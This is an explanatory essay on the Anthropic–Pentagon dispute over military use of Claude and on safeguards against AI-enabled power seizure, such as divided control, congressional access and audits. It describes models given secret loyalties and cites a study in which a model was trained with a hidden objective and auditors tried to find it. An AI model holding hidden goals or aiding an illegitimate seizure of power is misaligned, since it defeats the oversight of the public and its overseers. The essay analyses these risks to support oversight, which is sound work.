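Governments and AI companies each have reason to fear the other's control of military AI. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, but the two later failed to agree on how the armed forces could use Claude. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the military, and by defence contractors in their Pentagon work.

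The Pentagon relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled against one of the designations. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court found that designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider continued use of Claude a national-security risk covered by the law. Both judges accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

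On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company argued the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argued that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company warned the ruling put others at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

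The Pentagon's and Anthropic's fears both correspond to ways of seizing power that Davidson and his co-authors describe. An army that depends on a company's model has to worry that the company could change it, switch it off or give it a secret loyalty. The company has to worry that leaders will use the model to watch citizens or replace soldiers who might refuse orders. Neither fear requires bad intentions on the part of Anthropic or the present government, because their future leaders would inherit the same powers.

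Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon is well placed to settle the limits on military use of AI. Nobody elected Anthropic, and its contract terms bind only its own customers. "All lawful purposes" is a broad permission, because no American law bans fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can change its own directive on human judgement over the use of force. Congress could set limits that bind every supplier and every administration, so that a company would not have to choose between its principles and its contracts. Under open competition, the Pentagon can look for a supplier with fewer objections, while a single national project might leave no independent company to object.

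### Safeguards that suit either path

Several safeguards would help whether there was one AI project or many. The oldest is to divide control. American missile crews need two officers to launch, although the president alone can give the order. In 2025, Anthropic introduced a similar rule requiring two people to approve access to its model weights. This makes theft by one employee harder but would not stop a plot by the company's leaders, who could change the rule. Buying from several suppliers also divides control, in this case between companies. The Pentagon did this in July 2025, when it gave contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

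Legislatures and courts also need AI of their own, or they will struggle to check a president or company whose AI works much faster than their staff. In August 2025, Anthropic offered all three branches of the American government Claude models that the public could already use, for $1. The 2026 framework for access before release, by contrast, serves the executive branch, so the president's officials may see a model's abilities weeks before Congress does. A small change, giving a congressional committee the same early access, would greatly strengthen oversight.

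Published rules for model behaviour let outsiders see what a developer has told its models to refuse. OpenAI published its Model Spec in 2024. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude prohibits the model from helping a group seize illegitimate and extreme power, even if Anthropic asks. But the constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and a coup would be more likely to involve a specialised military or internal model. Outsiders also can't tell from a published rule whether a model follows it.

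Audits for hidden loyalties could provide some of that proof. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team without it failed. This suggests that auditors need much more than the ability to question a model. The test was easier than a real case would be, because nobody had designed the model to defeat an audit, and its aim was to get high marks from a scoring system rather than to serve a person.

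Governments may need extra powers in an AI emergency. Expiry dates can stop these powers from becoming permanent, but simple ones often fail. Under a 1976 American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents have renewed the emergency Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year since. South Africa's stricter constitution limits an emergency to 21 days unless parliament extends it. Each extension lasts at most three months, and every extension after the first needs support from 60% of members. Making renewal harder each time would suit emergency powers over AI well, though the periods might have to be shorter if AI were advancing very quickly.

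Most of these measures protect against a seizure of power. To counter erosion, Kulveit and colleagues suggest reserving important decisions for people, taxing AI revenue and giving each citizen an AI delegate to represent their interests. They expect limits on AI to be mainly stopgaps, because countries that adopted them alone could lose power to those that didn't. They also write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" to stop the erosion.

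They also recommend faster and more representative democratic procedures, which Taiwan has tried. In 2024 it invited about 450 randomly chosen citizens to discuss online scams in small video groups, where AI helped run the discussions and summarise the results. That year parliament passed a law making platforms responsible for fraudulent advertisements. Most people already wanted action against scams, so the harder test will be an issue on which citizens disagree with the companies or officials who run the AI.
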